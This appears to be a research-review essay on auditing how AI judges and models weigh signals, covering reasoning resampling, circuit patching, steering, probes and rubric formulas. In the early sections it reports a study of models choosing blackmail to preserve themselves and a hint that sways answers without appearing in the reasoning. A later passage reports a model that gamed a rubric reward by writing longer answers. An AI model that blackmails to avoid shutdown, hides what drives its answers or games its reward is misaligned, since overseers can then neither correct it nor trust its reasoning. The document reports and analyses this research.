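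Bogdan and colleagues found that, on ten difficult mathematics problems, sentences about planning or reconsidering had larger effects than sentences that carried out calculations. Weighing evidence may work differently. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to 18 invented, ambiguous criminal cases in which a model had to decide between guilty and innocent. Sentences that recalled facts of the case generally had the largest effects. The result is tentative because it comes from a five-day training project, but it makes sense that which facts the model repeats would matter when the facts point in both directions. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz also interrupted a model after each sentence to demand a verdict, and found that it sometimes changed its verdict late in its reasoning.

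Resampling once may not be enough, because the same idea can reappear a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They studied a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

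The result shows that writing the survival sentences had little effect on the model's decision. The researchers suggest that the sentences are rationalisations, which may be so. But removing them left in place whatever in the prompt led the model to write them, and that could still have had a large effect on the decision.

The same paper shows that a signal can influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The researchers took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint and added the reasoning one sentence at a time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual, so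 the hint had influenced many small decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

An auditor who reads such a text may find nothing wrong with any sentence in it. Comparing many texts works better. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assess identical résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities, a kind of influence that models virtually never mention. The researchers grouped similar sentences and measured how each group affected the model's decision. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. They then compared how often each group of sentences appeared for different names. If a lender's model wrote "unstable income" more often for one group of applicants than for another with identical records, and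 that phrase lowered the approval rate, the auditor would have found both the bias and the reasoning through which it affected decisions.

### Using a self-report in an audit

A self-report is most useful as a source of hypotheses. If it mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, the auditor should add neighbourhood to the regression and vary it in designed cases, even if nobody expected it to matter. If it mentions a forbidden signal, the auditor should test that signal straight away, because a false mention would have no obvious explanation.

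A signal's absence from the report is much weaker evidence, since the hotel reasons almost never mentioned list position. The auditor still has to vary a signal to show that the system ignores it.

When the reported and fitted weights disagree, the auditor can check which are right by removing each signal in turn and seeing which removal changes the verdict, as *Superficial Beliefs* did. Anyone who plans to pass a model's explanation on to the person it concerns should run the same check first. If a model refuses a loan and gives high debt as the reason, the lender can resubmit the application with low debt. If the model still refuses, lower debt alone would not have got the applicant approved.

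## Tracing the combination inside the network

An auditor with a copy of the network can also look inside it to see how it combines the signals. The auditor can't always tell this from the verdicts alone, because the loan screen and a plain weighted sum can approve exactly the same applicants. But a network that computed the loan screen's score would probably contain something that responds only when an applicant has both sufficient income and a good repayment history, while a network that computed the weighted sum would not need it.

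### Layers, the running state and patching

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a state, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer calculates something from the state and adds the result to it. The state at any layer is therefore the initial representation of the text plus everything that earlier components have added (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

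These components are attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLPs, small networks inside each layer that transform the information at a single token. The state at the last token determines what the model writes next, such as a rating.

A component can multiply two signals before it adds the result, so the model's aggregation rule need not be a weighted sum even though the components' outputs are added together. Suppose a network runs the loan screen with three components, which add 10·I, 20·H and 30·I·H to the score, where I is income and H is repayment history. Only the third component combines the two signals.

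Patching can locate such a component. The auditor runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, express the result as

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt),

where X is an output such as the expected rating, "clean" refers to the original input and "corrupt" to an altered one. An effect of 1 means that the copied value restores the original output, and 0 means that it makes no difference. Suppose the clean applicant has sufficient income and a good history, and scores 60, while the corrupt one has only the income, and scores 10. Copying the value of the 20·H component raises the score from 10 to 30, an effect of 0.4. Copying the value of the 30·I·H component raises it to 40, an effect of 0.6. So most of what a good history does for this applicant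 happens where it meets income.

Patching can also show whether a judge represents two criteria separately before combining them, and whether it represents a signal correctly but doesn't use it in its overall judgement.

### How two judges rate a flawed summary

Vasava and Jiang studied Themis and Prometheus, two 32-layer models with 8 and 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained as judges. The models rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4o inserted one error into each summary. There were eight kinds of error, ranging from a wrong preposition to a swapped name. For each kind, Vasava and Jiang drew 200 pairs of clean and flawed summaries and kept those where the error changed the rating.

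In both judges, the MLPs in the first six layers registered the altered word. Attention heads below layer 15 then compared it with the neighbouring words or with the article, depending on the error, and passed the result to the last token, mostly around layers 13 to 15 in Themis. Above layer 15, the MLPs turned the result into a rating. In Themis, patching an MLP at the last token had an average effect of 0.010 below layer 15 and 0.125 above it. In Llama-3-8B, the general model Themis was built from, the figures were 0.056 and 0.131. Training as a judge seems to have reduced the early layers' effect more than it added anything new.

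To see when the rating forms, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the running state at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In Themis, the five possible ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22, and their probability rose steeply at layer 26. In Prometheus, the steep rise came at layer 25. The rises occurred at the same layers on a second collection of articles.

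The lens shows when a rating becomes readable, which may be later than when the network settles it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) compared when a choice was settled and when it became readable in 39 open models that chose between two answers. Patching could reliably flip the choice at a median of 58% of the way through the network, but the lens could not read it until 91%. When the models scored one answer against a rubric, patching worked only at 90% to 100%. It is therefore plausible that Themis and Prometheus, which also score one text at a time, settle their ratings late.

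Vasava and Jiang also switched off each of the 1,024 attention heads in turn. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contain 6% of the heads but 30% of those whose removal had an appreciable effect. Some of these heads pushed towards the lower rating and others against it. Vasava and Jiang describe these two layers as implementing the verdict, which is too strong because 70% of the influential heads were in other layers.

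More importantly, every summary contained only one error, so the study can't show how a judge combines a wrong date with clumsy grammar. Themis rated summaries with swapped names or reversed meanings 2, and those with wrong tenses 4. These are ratings that anyone could have read from the output, not weights. To study the combination, researchers would need summaries with neither of two errors, with each one alone, and with both. They could then look for the first layer where the effect of both errors together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

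### One evaluator, several answer formats

An AI judge can give different answers to the same question when only the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers would be consistent if the model says "Yes" only above 3. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such discrepancies inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used five tasks, including grammar, sentence similarity, restaurant reviews and preferences between AI answers.

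The researchers traced circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. For each task, they built pairs of prompts that deserved different ratings and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in ratings. They then started from a run on the corrupted prompt in each pair and restored the most important connections one after another. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference.

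The researchers repeated the tracing with the same items in a yes/no or similar format. The circuit for this format and the rating circuit share some components, mostly in the middle and late layers, and the researchers call this shared part the latent evaluator. The remaining components are each specific to one format. Of 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B on the grammar task, three appeared in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes/no circuit.

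Switching off the latent evaluator destroyed the models' ratings. It also harmed their general knowledge, though usually less than switching off an equally large random set of components. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator, and to 20% without the random sets. This comparison favours the idea that the evaluator is separate from general knowledge, because the random sets could come from any depth, and some layers may be harder to do without for reasons unrelated to judgement. The evaluator was clearly not separate in Gemma-3-12B, whose score fell from 79% to 18% without the evaluator, but only to 56% without the random sets.

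In the most direct test, the researchers recorded the latent evaluator's internal values while a model processed a prompt that deserved five stars. They then inserted those values while the same model answered a yes/no question whose answer would normally be negative. If the evaluator carries the judgement regardless of format, the answer should become positive. The table shows the percentage of answers that did.

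| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| AI answers | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

An asterisk marks results from at most 26 pairs. (Entailment means judging whether one sentence follows from another.)

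Feldhus and colleagues conclude that a stable judgement passes through fragile, format-specific branches, some of which don't work with the transplanted values. That fits Qwen2.5-7B very well. But in 17 of the 24 results, the transplant changed half of the answers or fewer, and the researchers acknowledge that the evaluator's own values might depend on the format in those cases. They favour their explanation partly because pushing the evaluator along a single internal direction still moved the output where the full transplant failed. The study shows that the models use much of the same machinery for different formats, but it provides strong evidence of a format-independent judgement in only some of them.

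Either way, weights fitted to a judge's scores from 1 to 5 may not describe its yes/no verdicts, so an auditor should use the format that the system uses in practice.

### A shared dimension of judgement

If different formats share an evaluator, different kinds of judgement might share one too. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that models place "what is good" and "what is true" on one internal dimension. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements of value, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its running state as it supported or opposed them. They found the direction along which the states for a balanced subset of the statements varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's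 choice.

To test whether the direction affects verdicts, the researchers added multiples of it to the model's running state (steering). This changed the model's ratings of news headlines as positive or negative, although the direction came from a different task. It also shifted choices between pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" (a slope of 0.80) but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana" (0.03). Steering affected judgements of both values and headlines in all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

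The researchers derived a separate direction from true and false statements about the alphabet, and the statements' positions along it correlated at 0.995 with their positions along the value direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems that truth and value lie on the same dimension, because positions along two directions can correlate perfectly even when the directions are at right angles. For example, this happens if all the true statements sit at the point (1, 1) on a graph and all the false ones at (0, 0). The steering results are better evidence, because pushing along the value direction also changed factual answers.

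The researchers also had the model reason about questions of alphabetical order or fact before answering, while they pushed it towards the true or the false answer. In the fitted formula, the strongest push towards falsehood divided the odds of a correct answer by about 870 on alphabetical order and 410 on the factual questions. The model's written reasoning often changed to match the answer it was pushed towards. For instance, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" to justify the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary.

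Lu and colleagues call this the subordination of reasoning, and suggest that the shared dimension steers a model towards a rationale for its verdict. Their experiment shows that this can happen under an artificial push. But their method adds the push to the state of every token, so it affects both the reasoning and the answer. The experiment does not show that, in ordinary use, the model reaches a verdict first and then argues for it.

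A shared dimension could help explain the halo effect if a judge's scores on separate criteria all depend partly on one general sense of approval. Lu and colleagues did not test criterion scores, so this is a guess.

### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge model may detect a signal but not use it. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. The choices of 50 open models matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even when averaged over both orders of the answers. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from a model's internal state, and it was right 84.6% of the time.

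Most of that gain could come from length, because a rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. So the models' internal states contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. But on two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric, reading the internal state gave no advantage.

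The probe learns from human labels how to combine the information it finds, much as the reweighting in *JudgeProfile* did. Its success shows that the judge's internal state contained the information needed for a better verdict, not that the judge had reached that verdict and then lost it. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore distinguish between showing that information is readable from the internal state, that changing the state changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information. They say they have established only the first two.

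The same interventions located some improper signals. Removing the few attention heads most involved in position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Deleting an internal direction that represented length changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but left the judges' agreement with people unchanged, so removing a bad signal was not enough to give them a better rule.

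### From symptoms to a diagnosis

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical case that is the clearest example of a model combining several signals. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and the model answered "visual disturbances", which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

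The researchers broke the model's internal state into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and drew a graph of which features activated which. The features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, although the word did not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

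That change is good evidence that the candidate diagnosis affected the answer. The graph also ranks the signals by their contribution, but only for this patient. Blood pressure might contribute much less if she were not pregnant, just as income is worth either 40 or 10 points on the loan screen, depending on repayment history. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* therefore says that such a graph can justify only "local" trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

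*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a broader but less detailed account, mapping where five models process ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama 3.3-70B, it locates most medical knowledge in the first half of the layers. The map suggests where to look for the step that combines symptoms, but does not give the rule for combining them. The paper also cites a study of an 8-billion-parameter medical model in which certain circuits detected symptoms whether the task was diagnosis, treatment or summarising. That suggests that reading the signals can be separate from combining them.

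### Whether a circuit reveals the weights

Finding a component does not show how much weight a signal gets. Someone can know that Themis passes errors to the last token around layer 13 without knowing how many points a wrong date takes off the rating. The simplest way to find out is to change the date and compare the ratings, which requires no internal access. Attention may not show the weights either, since it did not match them in the letter-counting experiment.

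Internal access could help more with signals that are hard to isolate in a text, such as an essay's completeness. If researchers could find the internal value that represents completeness, they could lower it without changing the length, much as they suppressed the preeclampsia features. The network might never produce the edited state by itself, so the result would need the same caution as a test on masked text.

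In a simple network, it can be possible to see how much weight each signal gets. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines 45 small networks trained to infer a hidden cause from observations. The researchers split the running state after an attention step into a constant, a term for each of two observations and an interaction. The two observation terms were almost equal in size and the interaction was negligible, so each observation counted about the same in either order. The state recorded which way the evidence pointed but not how many observations supported it. A system that has to treat two independent reports as stronger evidence than one would therefore need more than equal weights.

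The usual shortcuts for finding circuits in large networks can miss interactions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) warns that many methods rely on local linear approximations, which predict the effect of a large change from the slope at one point. For a loan applicant with neither signal, the slope of the score is 10 for income and 20 for repayment history. The approximation therefore predicts that gaining both will add 30 points, but it adds 60. For an applicant with both, the slopes are 40 and 50, so the approximation predicts that losing both will remove 90 points, when it removes 60.

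Feldhus and colleagues used slopes to choose connections, then checked the choice by restoring those connections. This check matters because estimates of a component's importance can differ from the effect of changing it. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked components by a common method, which adds up each component's direct contribution to the output, and by the effects of switching components off. The two rankings correlated at only 0.31. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the effect of the biases they studied passed through later components, where the common method doesn't measure it.

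### Larger models and unexplained computation

Some broad patterns recur across models of different sizes and makers, such as verdicts becoming sensitive to patching in the middle layers, but the details are less consistent. The transplant that changed every verdict Qwen2.5-7B gave on AI answers changed 41% of the verdicts from the 14-billion-parameter version. Feldhus and colleagues found that larger models tend to route a judgement through several equivalent pathways, so a circuit traced in one sample may be only one of several that can produce the judgement. Mukherjee and Sitaram's collection includes a model with 405 billion parameters, but they did not intervene on their largest judges.

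The judges in *Beyond Scores* and the circuit study gave their ratings immediately, but frontier models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In the letter-counting task, written reasoning made the weights nearly equal, so a circuit traced from direct answers could describe the wrong rule for a judge that reasons first.

Even in the small models, these accounts are less complete than their figures make them appear. A set of 200 connections that recovers nearly all of a rating difference explains only why two closely matched prompts get different ratings. It leaves out the processing that the prompts share, such as how the model represents the article and the concept of a rating. About 74% of the variance at the layer of Lu and colleagues' direction lies in other dimensions. Anthropic's researchers describe the preeclampsia graph as partial, and their method does not explain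 why attention heads select the tokens they do. In another case, the model suggested asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The graph showed only weak links from his symptoms to the heart condition behind that suggestion, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another.

Interventions inside networks have located particular biases and intermediate conclusions, and changed verdicts by editing them. But none of these studies recovered the full rule a working judge uses to combine signals. An auditor who finds an improper signal in a circuit can confirm it by changing that signal in the input. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because the signal may act through a part of the network that the method missed.

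## Replacing the overall judgement with an explicit formula

If an organisation cannot find out how its AI system combines signals, it can have the system score each signal separately and then use a published formula to combine the scores into an overall judgement.

### The usual formula and the veto

For a rubric of pass/fail criteria, the usual formula is the one that *LifeSearch* uses:

score = Σₖ wₖ·zₖ / Σₖ wₖ,

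where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that this sum assumes that criteria contribute independently and linearly.

Because of that assumption, an answer with a disqualifying fault can still pass. Suppose a rubric for medical advice has nine criteria of weight 1, for qualities such as a clear layout and a polite tone, and one of weight 5 that requires a safe dose. An answer that meets the first nine but recommends a dangerous dose scores 9/14, or 64%, and passes if the pass mark is 50%.

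Raising the weight of the dose criterion doesn't solve the problem. The dangerous answer fails only if that weight is above 9, but then an answer that gives a safe dose and meets none of the other criteria passes. A veto rejects both answers:

score = z_dose · (Σₖ wₖ·zₖ / Σₖ wₖ).

With the original weights, the dangerous answer now scores 0 and the other one scores 5/14, or 36%. But a single misreading by the judge can now reduce a good answer's score to zero. If a rubric has three vetoes and the judge wrongly applies each one to 5% of good answers, independently, about 14% of good answers will score zero.

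Negative weights are a milder remedy, because enough merit can still outweigh a fault. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), an answer earns 50 of 60 possible units for its merits and loses 30 for its faults, which leaves 20 of 60, or 33.3 out of 100. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead turns each pitfall into a criterion that an answer meets by avoiding it, so even an empty answer earns credit. With one merit of weight 10 and one pitfall of weight 5, an empty answer scores 5/15, or 33%, whereas subtracting penalties would give it zero.

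Minor criteria can also add up to outweigh an important one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, an answer gets credit three times for one recommendation because three criteria overlap. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, limits this by fixing the total weight of each category, so adding checks to a category only splits the same weight among more of them.

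The published weights can still differ from the real ones if the judge returns graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally even when the judge correctly tells good from bad on each. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 for accurate answers and 0.05 for inaccurate ones, but 0.6 for clear answers and 0.4 for unclear ones. Accuracy then moves the total by 0.9 and clarity by 0.2, so accuracy counts 4.5 times as much.

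### Simple formulas against human judges

Psychologists compared formulas with overall judgements long before language models existed. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies in which weighted sums predicted outcomes such as success in graduate school better than trained professionals did. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that weighted sums could do this even with poorly chosen weights.

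The table shows how well several kinds of prediction correlated with the truth in the studies he summarised. Each random weight had the right sign but a random size. The last column uses weights fitted by regression and tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
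| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of artificial shapes | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison. Some rows are weaker evidence than others, because the judges who predicted grades were graduate students themselves and the 0.19 figure for an admissions committee comes from only 23 students.

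The last row shows auditors that a simple formula can predict very well and still have the wrong form, as the additive fit to the loan screen did. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and greyness. This rule consisted entirely of interactions, yet a plain sum of the three signals correlated 0.97 with it.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and reading signals but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. A rubric formula divides the work in the same way, with the language model scoring each feature and the formula combining the scores.

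Equal weights do well because moderate changes in weights often make little difference. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although each gives double weight to a different signal. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 0.93. But if they correlate at −0.5, as accuracy and brevity might, the figure falls to 0.50, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

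The method requires each signal to count in the same direction whatever the other signals are, and someone has to know that direction. The earlier screen breaks this condition because it rewards low debt in salaried applicants and penalises it in business owners. The signals must also be on a common scale, because test scores in the hundreds would otherwise outweigh grades between 3 and 4. Fitted weights do better than equal ones when data is plentiful, which Dawes puts at 15 to 20 cases per signal. The study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients and 11 signals, and regression clearly did better there.

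Most importantly, the judges and the formulas had the same information. Dawes found no study in which experts did better under that condition, but an expert who knows something the formula leaves out might. But even specialists can do worse than a very simple rule. When 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74% of the time on average, while predicting from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

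For language models too, weights seem to matter less than the choice of criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared different ways of weighting and grouping the same criterion scores from an LLM judge. No scheme was consistently better, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more.

### Scoring criteria separately or together

A formula needs a score for each criterion, and a judge can produce these scores one at a time or all at once. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods in September 2026, using three LLM judges and the 5,003 human-labelled pairs described earlier. In one run, each request contained a submission and a single criterion, while in the other it contained the submission and the whole rubric, and the judge returned a verdict on every criterion. The researchers also repeated the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the submissions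 to see how often verdicts changed when the request stayed the same.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, whole rubric minus separate (points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed on an exact repeat | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
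| Cost of separate scoring relative to whole rubric | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

Neither method was generally more accurate. Accuracy changed significantly in four of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset. Reading the whole rubric raised accuracy by about six points each for Luna and Gemini on essays by learners of English, but lowered it by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on AI assistants' replies. Without the essays, none of the overall differences is statistically significant.

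The choice of method still affects individuals. Almost a quarter of Luna's verdicts differed between the two methods, well above the 13.8% that changed in a repeat run. Some of the excess could come from unannounced changes to the models, because the two runs were eight days apart. An organisation that publishes its formula should also publish how it obtains the scores, since the same formula can give the same person a different result depending on how they were obtained.

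Sunkavalli's audit found that separate scoring reduces the halo effect, which is a better reason to use it than accuracy. Separate scoring took 4.9 times as many requests but less than doubled the cost.

### Weighting criteria by certainty

A judge may be sure that an answer has fewer than 100 words but unsure whether its tone is kind. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, proposed in October 2026 that uncertain judgements should count for less. Their method asks the judge about each criterion with six differently worded prompts that mean the same thing, and takes the majority vote. It then compares the vote with N earlier judgements whose right answers are known:

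raw weight = (1 + number of earlier judgements with an error of at least d) / (N + 1).

Here d is the share of the six replies that disagreed with the majority, and the error of an earlier judgement is the share of its replies that were wrong. A unanimous vote has d = 0 and a raw weight of 1. A four-to-two vote has d = 1/3, so if a fifth of the earlier judgements had errors of at least 1/3, its raw weight is about 0.2. Dividing each raw weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

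The researchers tested this on five benchmarks in which the judge must identify the better of two answers. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3 as judges and calibrated with about 2,000 labelled judgements. In all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, the method was more accurate than giving every criterion the same weight, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Voting over the six prompts with equal weights gave much smaller gains and sometimes none, so most of the improvement came from the weights.

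Equal weights are a weak baseline, however. They often produce exact ties, which earn half credit in these tests, and any informative set of unequal weights could break those ties. The comparison included other ways of using certainty but no weights based on importance, so it does not show that weighting by certainty works better than weighting by importance.

An auditor should also check what the weights measure. Suppose the judge in the medical example votes four to two that the dose is dangerous, and unanimously that the answer meets the nine minor criteria. Equal weights give the answer a score of 9/10, or 90%. Certainty weights give it 9/9.2, or 98%. Doubt about the most serious criterion has raised the score, but it would be more sensible to send the case to a person.

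The weights also differ between answers, which can reverse an obvious ranking. Suppose answer A narrowly passes two criteria and clearly fails a third, while answer B clearly passes the first and narrowly fails the other two. A passes every criterion that B passes, plus one more. But with raw weights of 1 for clear votes and 0.2 for narrow ones, A scores 29% (0.4/1.4) and B scores 71% (1/1.4).

Better weights cannot make up for a poor list of criteria. Pan, Yang and colleagues replaced the human-audited criteria on one benchmark with criteria written by a language model, and Qwen's accuracy with equal weights fell from 79.1% to 53.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Certainty weights raised it only to 55.1%.

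### Formulas learned from data

Where there are enough past cases with known outcomes, a computer can learn the formula. A generalised additive model has the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each f is a curve fitted to the data. A lender could plot the curve for income and see, for example, that extra income stops helping above a certain level. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because its lines are straight.

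Additive models still leave out interactions unless their designers include them. The loan screen's signals are yes or no, so each curve has only two points and the model is the weighted sum again. Adding a term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for income and repayment history lets the model recover the extra 30 points exactly. Ten signals make 45 pairs, and a model with a term for every pair is much harder to read.

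These models need signals that are already numbers or categories. A concept bottleneck model can start from raw data such as a photograph or a medical scan. One network estimates a value for each of a set of named concepts, and a second step, often a weighted sum, calculates the verdict from those estimates. In principle, someone can read the estimates, correct a wrong one and see how the verdict changes.

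The weakness of this design is leakage, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes as concepts carrying information that helps to predict the verdict but isn't part of their meaning. Suppose a lender's network estimates the probability that an applicant has low debt. It gives 0.91 to low-debt applicants from one neighbourhood and 0.93 to those from another. Every estimate is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the second step can learn to use the difference. If it does, the lender's formula rewards applicants for where they live while appearing to reward them for low debt.

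*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's estimate of it, Y is the correct verdict, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If half of all applicants repay and debt has no connection with repayment, the true concept carries zero bits about repayment. If the decimals of the estimate revealed exactly who repays, the estimate would carry one bit, and all of it would be leakage. An estimate can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives a separate score for each type.

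A leakage score near zero can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured four designs, with one training run each. Three had leakage scores of 0.05 to 0.11 for information about the verdict, and the fourth had 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicted the verdict from the image instead of from its concepts, so training did little to push extra information into the concepts. An auditor therefore has to check that the verdict depends on the concepts before trusting a low score.

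Rounding the estimates to yes or no removes the information hidden in the decimals, but systematic mistakes can still carry hidden information. Blocking every route around the concepts can make the model substantially worse at its task, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A large drop in performance suggests that the list of concepts is missing something important. The lender could test for leakage directly by changing the address on an application, keeping the debts the same, and checking whether the low-debt estimate changes.

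### Choosing between a formula and an overall judgement

The best argument for a formula is that people can dispute it. An applicant can see which criteria they failed and recompute the score, and a lender can change a weight without retraining anything. A formula also separates arguments about values from arguments about facts. Dawes describes a 1970s dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should carry. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which properties of a bullet mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The City Council accepted the resulting bullet, which was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to injure people seriously.

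Denver's experts rated measurable properties. When a language model rates an essay's reasoning, the criterion scores are hard to check, even though the arithmetic that combines them is transparent. *Autorubric* compared two LLM judges on 931 criteria for research reports from three AI systems. On the most heavily weighted criteria for the top-ranked system, the judges agreed 77.2% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Criteria about observable facts, such as whether an answer names a maximum dose, reduce this problem.

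Formulas also leave out anything that isn't on their list of criteria. A loan rubric may have no line for an applicant who was in hospital during the months of missed payments. In training, a model can learn to satisfy the list at the expense of everything else. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compared two rewards for training a medical model. One was calculated by formula from separate criterion scores, and the other was a single score that a judge gave after reading the whole rubric. After 200 training steps, the model trained with the formula scored higher on HealthBench Hard, a medical benchmark, by 56.2 to 50.5. But its answers had grown to about twice the length of the other model's, and after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8, against 31.9. The report suggests this may be because the formula keeps adding reward for each additional criterion met, whereas the judge's single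 score stops rising once further points no longer improve the answer as a whole. The developers chose the single score.

An overall judgement is therefore still better when the importance of each criterion changes from case to case, or when nobody can list in advance what will matter. It can also be better when a strong judge already combines the signals well, as the largest judge in *JudgeProfile* did on one benchmark. A formula suits repeated decisions of one kind, such as loans, where the relevant signals are known and the applicant needs a reason they can challenge.

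An organisation can also use both methods and base the decision on the formula. If an application scores well on the formula but the model's overall judgement is a firm refusal, a person should review it. The model may be using a signal that it should ignore, or one that should be added to the formula.

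## Access, concealment and the legal duty to explain

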